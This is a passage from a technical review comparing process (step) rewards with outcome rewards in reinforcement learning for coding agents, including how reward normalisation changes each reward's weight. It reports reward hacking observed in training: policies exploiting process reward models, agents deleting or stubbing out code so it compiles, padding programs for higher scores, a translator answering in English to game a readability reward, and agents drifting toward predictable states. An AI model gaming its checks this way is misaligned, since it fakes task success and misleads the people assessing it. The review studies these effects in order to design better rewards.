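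HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021 and consist mostly of short functions, for which Dai and colleagues found step scores least useful. Language models have also seen some of the problems before. An analysis cited in *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP in public training data. A model that remembers a solution will pass the tests regardless of which reward it was trained with, which makes differences between rewards harder to see.

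Cui and colleagues trained a model on both mathematics and code using PRIME, which derives token scores from test results. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base and report an average improvement of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks over the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. That figure therefore includes gains from outcome rewards. It also averages over different subjects, so it doesn't isolate how much the token scores added on code.

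*PRM-PBE* applies a PRM to programming by example, in which the model infers a program from sample inputs and outputs. The PRM learns from pairs of better and worse reasoning steps. PPO then trains the policy, which reaches an average pass rate of 56.61%. The method also orders the training tasks by difficulty, so the pass rate reflects both the PRM and the task ordering.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

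*DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported a gain from step scores in a model of 1.3 billion parameters, but DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter model behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) without them. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, received rewards only for correct answers and the right format. It trained for 10,400 training steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. After training, it solved 58.8% of medium and 17.1% of hard problems on a later edition of LiveCodeBench.

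*DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems with PRMs:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling does not scale.
- A policy will inevitably learn to exploit a PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

The first objection applies less to code, where a line or an agent's turn is a natural unit, although the reasoning before the code has no such boundaries. The second is consistent with the labeling errors found in every method of scoring steps. The third also led DeepSeek to avoid trained outcome reward models on reasoning tasks, so it applies to learned reward models in general. PRIME updates the PRM on the policy's own rollouts to try to address it.

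DeepSeek concluded that PRMs can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation they required. It gave no figures and did not describe the PRM it tried, and it cautioned that its failure does not show that PRMs can't work. Its account is useful because the team had good reason to want step scores to succeed, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

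In the report's early trials, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, a mathematics contest, for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but it substantially improved models with 32 billion or more. A comparison of two rewards at 7 billion parameters may therefore give a different result in a much larger model, and the change could favor either reward.

### Line scores in search

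Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback without training the policy. Their method, ORPS (outcome-refining process supervision), searches for a solution to one problem at a time. The model writes its reasoning and a complete program, and ORPS runs the program on tests that the model also wrote. The model then criticises the result and scores it. ORPS keeps the best attempts and prompts the model to improve them.

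Yu and colleagues varied what the judge scored and whether it had been specially trained, using LBPP, a set of 162 difficult problems. "Line" here means a line of reasoning, not of code. The table gives pass@1 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Judge | Scores each line of reasoning | Scores the complete program |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no extra training | 38.3% | 59.9% |
| Trained reward model | 32.1% | 37.0% |

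Scoring complete programs worked better than scoring unfinished reasoning with both judges. However, only a judge of complete programs can use the results of running them. When Yu and colleagues removed execution results from ORPS, the share of problems it solved fell from 59.9% to 43.8%. That drop of 16.1 points is about three quarters of the gap between ORPS and scoring unfinished reasoning, which solved 38.3%. This suggests that most of the advantage came from running the program rather than from judging it as a whole.

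Longer searches made one PRM less useful. This PRM was trained on 13,644 labels that GPT-4o wrote for lines of reasoning. A search guided by it solved 44.4% of LBPP with 20 model calls per problem, but only 35.8% with 100. Over the same range, ORPS rose from 48.4% to 64.2%. A likely explanation is that a longer search has more chances to find solutions that the PRM scores too highly. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk because it also selects for high scores.

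Another PRM was trained on 836 steps, which three of the researchers spent 12 hours each checking. It scored 40.7% with 20 calls and 42.0% with 100. The checkers agreed only moderately with one another, and 836 steps is very little training data, so the experiment is better evidence against PRMs trained on small hand-checked datasets than against the kind that Dai and colleagues trained on many thousands of programs.

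### What developers of large models disclose

Developers of large coding models published little about step scores in 2026. The rewards they describe depend mostly on the finished attempt, even though many of these models work as agents over long sessions.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives an explicit reward formula, which has no term for individual steps. An attempt earns 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty proportional to its cost, with a separate penalty rate for each effort level a user can choose. Cognition started from Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, and training with this reward still raised its score on the company's FrontierCode benchmark from 44.2% to 50.0%. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning for general, agentic and coding tasks but does not specify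 the rewards.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used an outcome reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of target checks passed, but it fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. After one pass through the tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks, rising from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. Mehta and colleagues describe no run with step scores, so the results don't show whether such scores would have improved the model further.

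*Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reward for contest-style programs is based on the share of tests passed and on failures such as running out of time or memory. For software engineering, the reward also uses checks for broken features and a judge that reviews the submitted change. The model did receive signals about intermediate results when it learned to search for information, where a good final answer is harder to verify than a program.

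*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that combines a main task objective with constraints on behavior and incentives for attempts that fail. These components cover more than passing tests, but they don't necessarily include a score for each step.

Kimi K2.5 learned to divide work among several copies of itself. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its reward combined the task result with bonuses for working in parallel and for making sure every copy finished. The developers reduced both bonuses to zero during training, leaving only the task result. The survey interprets the bonuses as helpful until the model had learned to delegate, but harmful if kept after that. It adds that the developers have not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

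## Do step scores help coding agents that work over many turns?

In the best controlled comparisons from 2026, step scores raised the success rates of coding agents by about five percentage points and made their sessions shorter. The case for training on test results alone is also strong, because an agent trained that way reached the top of a public leaderboard.

In each turn, an agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as opening a file, editing it or running the compiler, and then receives the output. The training update skips that output because the policy didn't write it. In software repair, a session can run to more than 100 turns, and GRPO with an outcome reward gives all of them the same advantage. But the agent may make ten pointless searches in a session that succeeds, or find the bug in one that fails because a later careless edit spoils the fix. The final check may also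 be weak, for example if it shows only that the code compiles.

### Repairing code that doesn't compile

*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, by Jia Li and colleagues, deals with both problems. The tasks came from failed builds in a company's internal system, and no tests were available. An agent can make such code compile by deleting the part that fails or replacing it with an empty function, so compiling doesn't prove the repair is right.

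The outcome reward therefore has three levels. A patch that doesn't compile gets 0, one that compiles but doesn't fix the problem properly gets 0.5, and a correct repair gets 1. Kimi-K2.5, a strong language model, distinguishes the last two by judging whether the patch does the same thing as a reference repair, which is the developer's own fix cut down to the changes needed to remove the error. The agent has no access to the reference.

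A strong model also scores every step, meaning each tool call, from 0 to 1, using the whole session and the same standard of correctness. Rereading a file scores low, while running the compiler starts from a higher score because it produces useful feedback. Only attempts that compile receive step scores.

#### Scores that change the size of the update

These scores don't enter the reward. They redistribute the update among the steps of an attempt. Let $s_i$ be the score of step $i$, and let $\bar s$ be the attempt's average score over all the tokens the policy wrote, so that longer steps count for more. The method multiplies each token's contribution to the update by its step's weight $\alpha_i$:

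$$\alpha_i = \begin{cases} s_i/\bar s & \text{if } \hat A > 0 \\ c\,\max(2 - s_i/\bar s,\ 0.1) & \text{if } \hat A < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat A$ is the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, and $c$ makes the weights average 1 over all tokens. Attempts that did worse than the group average use inverted weights, so bad steps receive most of the penalty.

Suppose an agent reopens a file it has already read, edits a faulty declaration, and then compiles. The three steps are equally long and score 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, so the average is 0.5.

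| Step | Score | Weighted advantage if the attempt has +1 | If the attempt has −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopens a file | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Edits the declaration | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Compiles | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Step scores don't change the total size of either column. The minimum weight of 0.1 matters when one step scores more than about twice the average. Without it, the weight could become negative, and the update would reinforce a step in an attempt it was supposed to discourage.

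With this method, step scores can never turn a failed attempt into a rewarded one. They also have no effect when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, because they only scale each attempt's advantage, which is then zero. The method can therefore improve credit assignment, but it can't provide a signal when every attempt in a group fails.

#### What the step scores added

Jia Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 1,110 tasks and evaluated it on 400 others. Each training group contained eight attempts at one task. After a first phase with the three-level reward, they continued training from the same checkpoint in three ways.

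| Reward after the shared checkpoint | Correct repairs | Patches that compile | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 47.5% | 84.3% | not stated |
| Three levels | 48.0% | 86.3% | 23.50 |
| Three levels, with step weights | 53.0% | 89.8% | 17.02 |

The untrained model had repaired 38.5% correctly. Step weights added 20 correct repairs out of 400. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and each method has only one result, so part of the gain could be luck. The 28% drop in steps is more convincing because it also appeared during training, where sessions shrank from about 21 steps to 14. The agent also ended more sessions by declaring the repair finished and hit the step limit less often.

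Removing the middle level of the reward made little difference to accuracy, with only two fewer correct repairs. Having some check of correctness mattered more. When the reward was for compiling alone, the compile rate rose sharply early on and then fell, while the share of correct repairs stagnated.

All these accuracy figures depend on judging whether a patch matches the reference, so a consistent mistake by the judge could affect both training and evaluation. The study is good evidence for step scores when the judge has a correct answer, but it is less informative about judges without one.

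### Credit for fixing tests along the way

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled comparison with real tests. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to resolve reported issues in software projects, using 1,952 Python tasks and 16 attempts per group. They measured the agent's progress in two ways instead of asking a model to judge each turn.

One measure is the share of relevant files the agent has seen, usually those that the reference patch changes. The other is the share of originally failing tests that now pass, minus a penalty if the agent has broken anything that used to work. A second copy of the environment calculates this by repeating every edit and running the hidden tests while the agent keeps working, which delayed a session by only about two seconds on average.

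The two measures form a potential, and each turn earns the change in it:

$$\Phi_t = 0.05\,\Phi_t^{\text{files}} + 0.2\,\Phi_t^{\text{tests}}, \qquad
r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}, \qquad
C_t = r_t + 0.2\sum_{u>t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u$$

The method adds the credit $C_t$ and a small penalty for badly formatted commands to the attempt's outcome advantage, which lies between −1 and 1. An edit that fixes two of four failing tests earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The turn before it earns 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018, because finding the right place to edit also deserves some credit. An edit that breaks one of 100 working tests loses 0.021. Breaking something and then repairing it brings no net gain in potential.

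Later changes count for less than a fifth, so this potential is more than a baseline and can identify particular turns, but it no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

The table compares this method with several others that Chaoqun Cui and colleagues reimplemented. G-RA rewards correct tool use by fixed rules, but only if the final result is good enough. SWE-TRACE has a language model judge sessions against a rubric written for the task. GiGPO and GraphGPO are the state-matching variants of GRPO from the DM-PRM experiments. Success rates are averaged over four attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks).

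| Training | Verified | Pro | Turns, Verified | Turns, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 | 111.6 |
| G-RA | 57.9% | 34.1% | 107.4 | 114.1 |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 34.7% | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9% | 35.1% | 91.4 | 89.7 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 | 120.6 |
| SWE-MILE without credit for progress | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 | 115.6 |
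| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 | 78.4 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ in little besides the step credit. Step credit added 4.4 points on Verified and 4.6 on Pro, and cut the number of turns by about 30%. Training with outcome rewards alone had made sessions much longer, probably because it reinforced every wasted turn in a successful session along with the useful ones. Credit for tests contributed more than credit for files. Removing test credit lowered the Verified score to 60.7%, and removing file credit lowered it to 62.0%.

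Methods that worked well in simulated households helped little with coding. GiGPO clearly beat GRPO on ALFWorld but added almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified. In ALFWorld, many attempts pass through the same room in the same condition, whereas two agents editing a large project rarely produce the same state.

The comparison is imperfect. Chaoqun Cui and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, and the two versions of SWE-MILE treat successful sessions that hit the turn limit slightly differently. The step credit also gives the learner more information, because it reveals hidden test results throughout the session and depends on knowing which files matter. But the gain also appeared when a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had to write entire repositories. With step credit it scored 33.1% on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 28.0% with GRPO, and 54.7% on a smaller benchmark, compared with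 51.3%.

Training also discarded any repair task on which all 16 attempts had the same result. The gain on repair tasks therefore came from better credit assignment on tasks with mixed results, as in the compile-repair study. Neither experiment tested whether step scores help an agent learn from tasks where it always fails.

### Going back and trying something else

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) score turns without hidden progress measures or a judge. After an attempt, they choose up to four turns at which the policy was uncertain, preferably edits. They restore the project to its state before each one, make the policy choose a different action and let it finish. The turn's advantage is the original result minus the new one. The original action gets +1 if the original attempt passed and the alternative failed, and 0 if both had the same result.

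With Qwen3-14B and three training runs per method, this method reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for GRPO. Replaying sessions takes a lot of time, so Yuanhao Li and colleagues also let GRPO train for the same number of hours. GRPO then completed 58% more attempts but improved only to 36.7%. But the advantage depends on fast replay. In a smaller test with one run per setting, it had disappeared once replay took four times as long.

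Another comparison separates the benefit of credit assignment, or knowing which decisions mattered, from the benefit of seeing more attempts. With equal computing budgets, GRPO scored 33.3%. Using the replays to find better attempts to learn from raised this to 34.4%, while using them to score individual turns raised it to 36.2%, so most of the gain came from credit assignment.

### The case for outcome rewards alone

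*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that outcome rewards have a poor reputation because researchers use them badly. Many projects sample only eight attempts per task, so on hard tasks most groups of attempts yield no update. At a 5% success rate, 83% of the remaining groups depend on one lucky success, whose advantage is seven times as large as that of each failure. With 32 attempts, 81% of groups contain both successes and failures, and only about 40% of those depend on a single success.

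The second problem they identify is policy drift. Agents often train repeatedly on a small set of tasks, so the policy can settle into a narrow range of behavior and stop exploring. Their method, CANOPY, uses a pass/fail reward and large groups, takes one update per batch of attempts, and keeps a light KL penalty.

Pu and colleagues tested the method mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as sending messages or managing payments. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks, with sessions of about 42 turns. Its average success rate on the standard test set rose from 32.4% to 83.2%, and a single run that scored 86.9% led the public leaderboard in February 2026. They then retrained the model with one change at a time and compared the results under a shorter session limit, where the full method scored 79.5%.

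| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for tests passed | 77.7% |
| No training on the hardest tasks | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% |
| Two smaller updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% |

Partial credit, the share of tests passed at the end of the session, changed the result least, lowering it slightly. Because this reward doesn't score individual steps, the result isn't a comparison with step scores. The run with groups of eight also used only a quarter as many attempts, so its 16.4-point drop combines the effects of smaller groups and less training data, as Pu and colleagues acknowledge.

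The same approach, with groups of 16, raised Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The starting score is much lower than in *SWE-MILE* because the agent had simpler tools, a much shorter session limit and no extended reasoning, so the two projects' final scores aren't comparable. Outcome rewards can therefore produce a large improvement, but this experiment had no version with step scores either, so we can't tell whether they would have added to it.

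In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite, that rewarding only complete success is not enough. Their agents plan trips that must fit a budget and other requirements. Before reinforcement learning, the agents learned from example sessions that averaged about nine tool calls. During reinforcement learning, they trained in groups of eight.

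| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Success plus whole categories of requirements met | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| The same plus partial credit within categories | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Partial credit first, success only later | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Rewarding only complete success was never the best of the four options, but it trailed the best by only 1.1 to 3.3 points on 1,000 test tasks, and it beat two of the other three at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that it is insufficient. After training with the most detailed partial-credit reward, the largest model's average on unrelated question-answering tasks also fell to 36.7%, from 41.9% before reinforcement learning. All four rewards score the finished plan, so Wu and colleagues didn't test step scores, which they suggest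 as future work.

### Exploration, task length or the final check?

Task length doesn't explain the disagreement. The agents in AppWorld took about 42 turns and did very well with outcome rewards, while the compile-repair agents took about 20 and still benefited from step scores. Longer sessions should make credit assignment harder, but none of these experiments varied only the length.

The quality of the final check matters, but it is mostly a separate question from whether step scores help. In the compile-repair study, a poor check led the agent towards shortcuts, and the remedy was a better outcome reward. In *SWE-MILE*, the final check was the project's own tests, and step credit still helped. Masud and colleagues also recommend test results as the main reward for resolving issues.

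A check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Pu and colleagues found that similar training runs stalled at about 47% on AppWorld while server faults were silently corrupting sessions, and reached 73% to 74% once the servers were stable. Jia Li and colleagues likewise excluded attempts ended by compilation timeouts or failed startups. When they switched off parts of this filtering in early runs, training often collapsed or became unstable. Such problems can easily have a larger effect than a five-point gain from step scores.

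Exploration explains more of the disagreement. For the smallest travel-planning model, a method that branches into new attempts at uncertain moments raised success from 30.1% to 37.5%, a larger gain than any change of reward produced. At 7 billion parameters, the same method did worse than plain GRPO. *SPROUT* (2026) used branching to train a 27-billion-parameter coding agent, returning to earlier points in an attempt and continuing with a hint. It beat plain GRPO by an average of 13.9 points over three benchmarks. In a test with another model, collecting attempts by going back without hints cut the success rate from 85.8% to 49.6%. Better exploration may therefore require information about individual steps, even if the reward doesn't use it.

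But exploration can't be the whole explanation. *SWE-MILE* used groups of 16, as Pu and colleagues did in their software-repair experiment, and threw out groups without mixed results. Its version without step credit therefore already had the kind of signal that Pu and colleagues say most outcome-only training lacks, yet step credit still added more than four points.

The two results might differ because of the number of attempts. CANOPY's main run used 259,200 attempts, or 2,880 for each of its 90 tasks, and about 2,700 GPU-hours. Its software-repair run made around 47 attempts per task, compared with about seven in the main runs of *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. With enough attempts, irrelevant differences between good and bad sessions average out, and the outcome reward reveals which turns matter. Step scores may provide the same information sooner. If so, they are most useful when each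 session takes a lot of compute, and their advantage should shrink as the number of attempts grows. Testing this would require training with and without step scores in groups of 32, using equal compute, which none of these teams did.

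## Why does the scale of a reward change how much it counts?

The effective weight of the step scores, meaning their actual influence on the update, depends on the balance weight λ, the units of the scores, the length of the attempt, how much both rewards vary within a group, and how the trainer normalises them. The same λ can therefore give the step scores almost no influence on one problem and complete control of the update on another.

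### Units and length

Multiplying every PRM score by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. If λ is 0.1 for a PRM that scores lines from 0 to 1, it has to be 0.01 to have the same effect for a PRM that makes the same judgments on a scale from 0 to 10. A line that scores 0.7 on the first scale scores 7 on the second, and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.01 × 7. A published λ is therefore hard to interpret without the range of the scores. Dai and colleagues used scores from −1 to 1, while a single token reward in PRIME may be only a few hundredths.

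If the trainer adds up the step scores, a program's length affects its reward. A 10-line program whose lines average 0.5 scores 5, and a 40-line program with the same average scores 20. At λ = 0.1, the longer program gains an extra 1.5, more than the reward of 1 for passing every test, so a policy could increase its reward by padding its programs. If the lines averaged −0.5, the longer program would instead receive 1.5 less than the shorter one. Averaging the scores removes this effect, but it makes each line count for less in a long program. A line that drops from 1 to 0 lowers the average by 0.1 in the 10-line program and by 0.025 in the 40-line one.

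*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) tested a change of scale on models learning to call software tools rather than to write programs. The reward was the sum of a format score, 0 or 1, and a correctness score from −3 to 3. In one experiment, the correctness score ranged only from −1 to 1, so both scores had the same maximum. Because GRPO normalises the sum, this is equivalent to tripling the weight of the format score.

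| Model | Accuracy, original scale | Accuracy, equal maximum scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 46.2% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.0% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1% | 42.5% |

All three models did worse when correctness and format had the same maximum score, though only the smallest did much worse. Its score for recognising when no available tool suited a request fell from 56.4% to 16.4%. Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should carry more weight than format. But the two rewards were still not equally strong, because correctness ranged over two points and format over one. In GRPO, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies among the attempts in a group.

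### Spread within a group

Let $R$ be an attempt's test result and $P$ its process reward, for example the average of its step scores. If the trainer adds them and then normalises the total within the group, the advantage is

$$\hat A = \frac{(R-\bar R) + \lambda\,(P-\bar P)}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where the bars mark group averages. The typical size of the process part, relative to the outcome part, is therefore

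$$\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_P}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations, or spreads, of the two rewards in the group. For a pass/fail reward, $\sigma_R = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if a share $p$ of the programs passes. The table applies these formulas to groups of 16, with λ = 0.5 and a process spread of 0.2. The figures are calculations, not measurements.

| Programs that pass | Outcome spread | Size of process part relative to outcome part |
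|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 1 of 16 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| None | 0 | Only the process part remains |

The same λ counts about twice as much on a problem that 1 of 16 programs solves as on a problem that half of them solve. It also counts about twice as much when 15 of 16 pass, because the spread of outcome rewards is the same as when only 1 passes.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proves a related result for any number of rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's spread divided by the spread of the total reward. This would give correlations of 0.98 for the test result and 0.20 for the process reward in the first row of the table, and 0.92 and 0.38 in the third.

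A good PRM tends to give higher scores to programs that pass, so the process and outcome rewards are correlated in practice. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the variance of the total reward then also includes their covariance. Much of the process reward repeats the test result, so the step scores change the update less than the ratio suggests.

A reward with a large spread can dominate training, as Ichihara and colleagues show in a translation experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the trained model answered in English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred the trained model to the untrained one in only 35.6%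 of comparisons. Normalising each reward separately raised this to 68.8%. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation raised it only to 42.6%, as one would expect, since the ratio of the two spreads stays the same.

### When every program fails, λ cancels

Suppose four programs all fail, and their process rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.173. With joint normalisation, the first program's advantage is

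$$\frac{\lambda\,(0.8-0.5)}{\lambda \times 0.173} = 1.73$$

and each of the others gets −0.58. Since λ multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, it cancels, and these advantages are the same for any positive λ. They are also exactly what the group would get if the first program had passed its tests and the others had failed.

A trainer who distrusts a PRM might set λ to 0.01 to limit its influence. This works in groups with mixed results but not in all-fail groups, which come from the hardest problems, where step labels tend to be least reliable. The small constant that software adds to the denominator makes little difference. If it is 0.000001, λ in this example would have to fall to about 0.00001 before the advantages shrank noticeably.

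Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of differences between process rewards, as it does with graded errors. Process rewards of 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, even if the extra 0.01 is just noise in the process reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation hurts when rewards are dense and noisy but makes little difference on mathematics with exact pass/fail rewards.

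Either of two changes to the formula preserves the effect of λ. The trainer can normalise each reward separately and then multiply the process part by λ, or subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the advantages for four programs, A to D, with the same process rewards as before and λ = 0.1. In the mixed group, only B passes.

| Normalisation | Mixed group: A / B / C and D | All-fail group: A / B, C and D |
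|---|---|---|
| Joint | −0.51 / 1.73 / −0.61 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| Separate | −0.40 / 1.67 / −0.64 | 0.17 / −0.06 |
| Joint, no division | −0.22 / 0.74 / −0.26 | 0.03 / −0.01 |

With joint normalisation, A's better step scores barely affect its advantage when B passes, but when B fails, they give A an advantage equivalent to a passing program's. With the other two methods, A's advantage in the all-fail group stays far below a passing program's.

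Dividing by the spread of a larger set of attempts also helps. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* divides by the spread of all steps in the batch. If some groups in the batch have mixed results, that spread doesn't shrink in proportion to λ.

### A test of the cancellation

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on agents in ALFWorld, the simulated household. The policy, Qwen3-4B, earned 10 points for completing a task and a step reward for correctly predicting what it would observe next. Each step reward was λ times the change in prediction accuracy, so the step rewards in an episode could total at most λ. The highest λ tested was 0.1, which is 1% of the reward for success.

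Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference. At all three settings, advantages in all-fail groups reached magnitudes of about 7 to 9, and the success rate ended at 0% or 1%. The agents had drifted towards situations where the next observation was easy to predict. The advantages exceeded 1.73 because the software normalised over all the steps in a group, up to 200, rather than over its four episodes. With so many values, a single unusual step can get an advantage of up to 14.

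The table gives the average success rate over the last six checks during training.

| Rewards and normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, with division | 49.5% |
| Both rewards, joint | 1.0% |
| Both rewards, joint, all-fail groups removed | 39.6% |
| Both rewards, separate | 31.2% |
| Both rewards, joint, no division | 51.6% |
| Task reward only, no division | 52.6% |

Leaving out the division restored normal performance, which is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse. Removing all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but it discarded a large share of the training data. Most rows report a single run, and each average has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the differences among the top scores mean little. The prediction reward didn't improve the agent under any method, so the experiment shows how a weak signal can dominate training but not what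 a useful step score would have added.

Separate normalisation avoided the collapse but still did worse than the task reward alone. A second run reached 42.2%, and both runs fell below their baselines in a larger final test. The size of the advantages doesn't explain this, because the step reward contributed at most about 0.07 in all-fail groups with separate normalisation, compared with 0.10 without any division. Wang attributes the weaker result to stretching the step rewards to a standard spread before λ shrinks them, which makes small, uninformative differences count as much as large ones.

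### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for separate normalisation, arguing that joint normalisation discards information even when attempts succeed. When a trainer compares two attempts using two yes/no rewards and one attempt earns neither, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results, so earning both rewards gives twice the advantage of earning one. It then normalises the sums over the whole batch to stop advantages from growing as trainers add more rewards. This step rescales every group by the same factor, so λ would cancel again only if outcomes were tied in every group in the batch.

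The programming experiment used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 24,000 problems. One version rewarded the share of tests passed and gave a bonus for correct answers within a length limit. Another added a third reward for programs that compiled and ran without crashing. The table gives the average share of tests passed and the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile, each for GRPO and then GDPO.

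| Test set | Tests passed, two rewards | Tests passed, three rewards | Faulty programs, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 67.2% / 68.3% | 68.1% / 67.8% | 20.3% / 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% / 65.8% | 65.6% / 65.6% | 3.9% / 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% / 71.2% | 69.5% / 69.4% | 2.5% / 1.8% |
| TACO | 45.1% / 48.4% | 44.4% / 45.1% | 30.0% / 28.0% |

With two rewards, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With three, the rates were about equal, and GDPO produced fewer faulty programs. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four test sets, by up to 3.3 points, but raised GRPO's on three of them. Normalising each reward separately gives every new reward a full share of the update, which may come at the expense of the main goal. None of these rewards scores individual steps, so the results concern normalisation in general.

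On *ToolRL*'s tool-calling task, GDPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%. Leaving out the division had worked well for Wang, but here accuracy was 29.3% and the model never produced the required format, which it produced 76.3% of the time under GRPO. A likely reason is that correctness ranged over six points and format over only one, so without the division, groups that differed widely in correctness produced much larger updates than groups that differed only in format. The amplification that was harmful in ALFWorld may therefore have helped the model learn the format here.

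Even with separate normalisation, λ gives only rough control. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 on mathematics problems, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. They explain that keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the policy learns it quickly even when the reward for it is small.

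Separate normalisation also removes differences in spread that a trainer might want to keep. If a PRM gives almost identical scores to every attempt, dividing by their spread makes the small differences between them count as much as confident judgments. DM-PRM's minimum divisor of 0.1 limits this effect. *PRPO* (2026) subtracts the average process reward but doesn't divide by the spread, so a PRM whose scores hardly vary has little influence.

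*PAPO* normalises the two rewards separately and adds them without a balance weight, on the grounds that both then have the same spread. But it compares process rewards only among correct answers. If incorrect answers get a process advantage of zero, the process part has a typical size of $\sqrt{p}$ over the whole group, where $p$ is the fraction of correct answers, compared with 1 for the outcome part. The process part's size is therefore 0.5 when a quarter of the attempts succeed and smaller on harder problems, which is the opposite of what happens with joint normalisation.

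A reward's effective weight can also change during training while λ stays fixed. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to evaluate answers and found that its reward for correct formatting stopped rising after about 50 steps. Once all attempts in a group earn the same format score, that reward contributes nothing, whatever its weight. If attempts follow the format 99% of the time, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight. But in a group with one badly formatted attempt, normalising each reward separately still gives that attempt a format advantage of −2.65 before weighting.

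### Which problems count most

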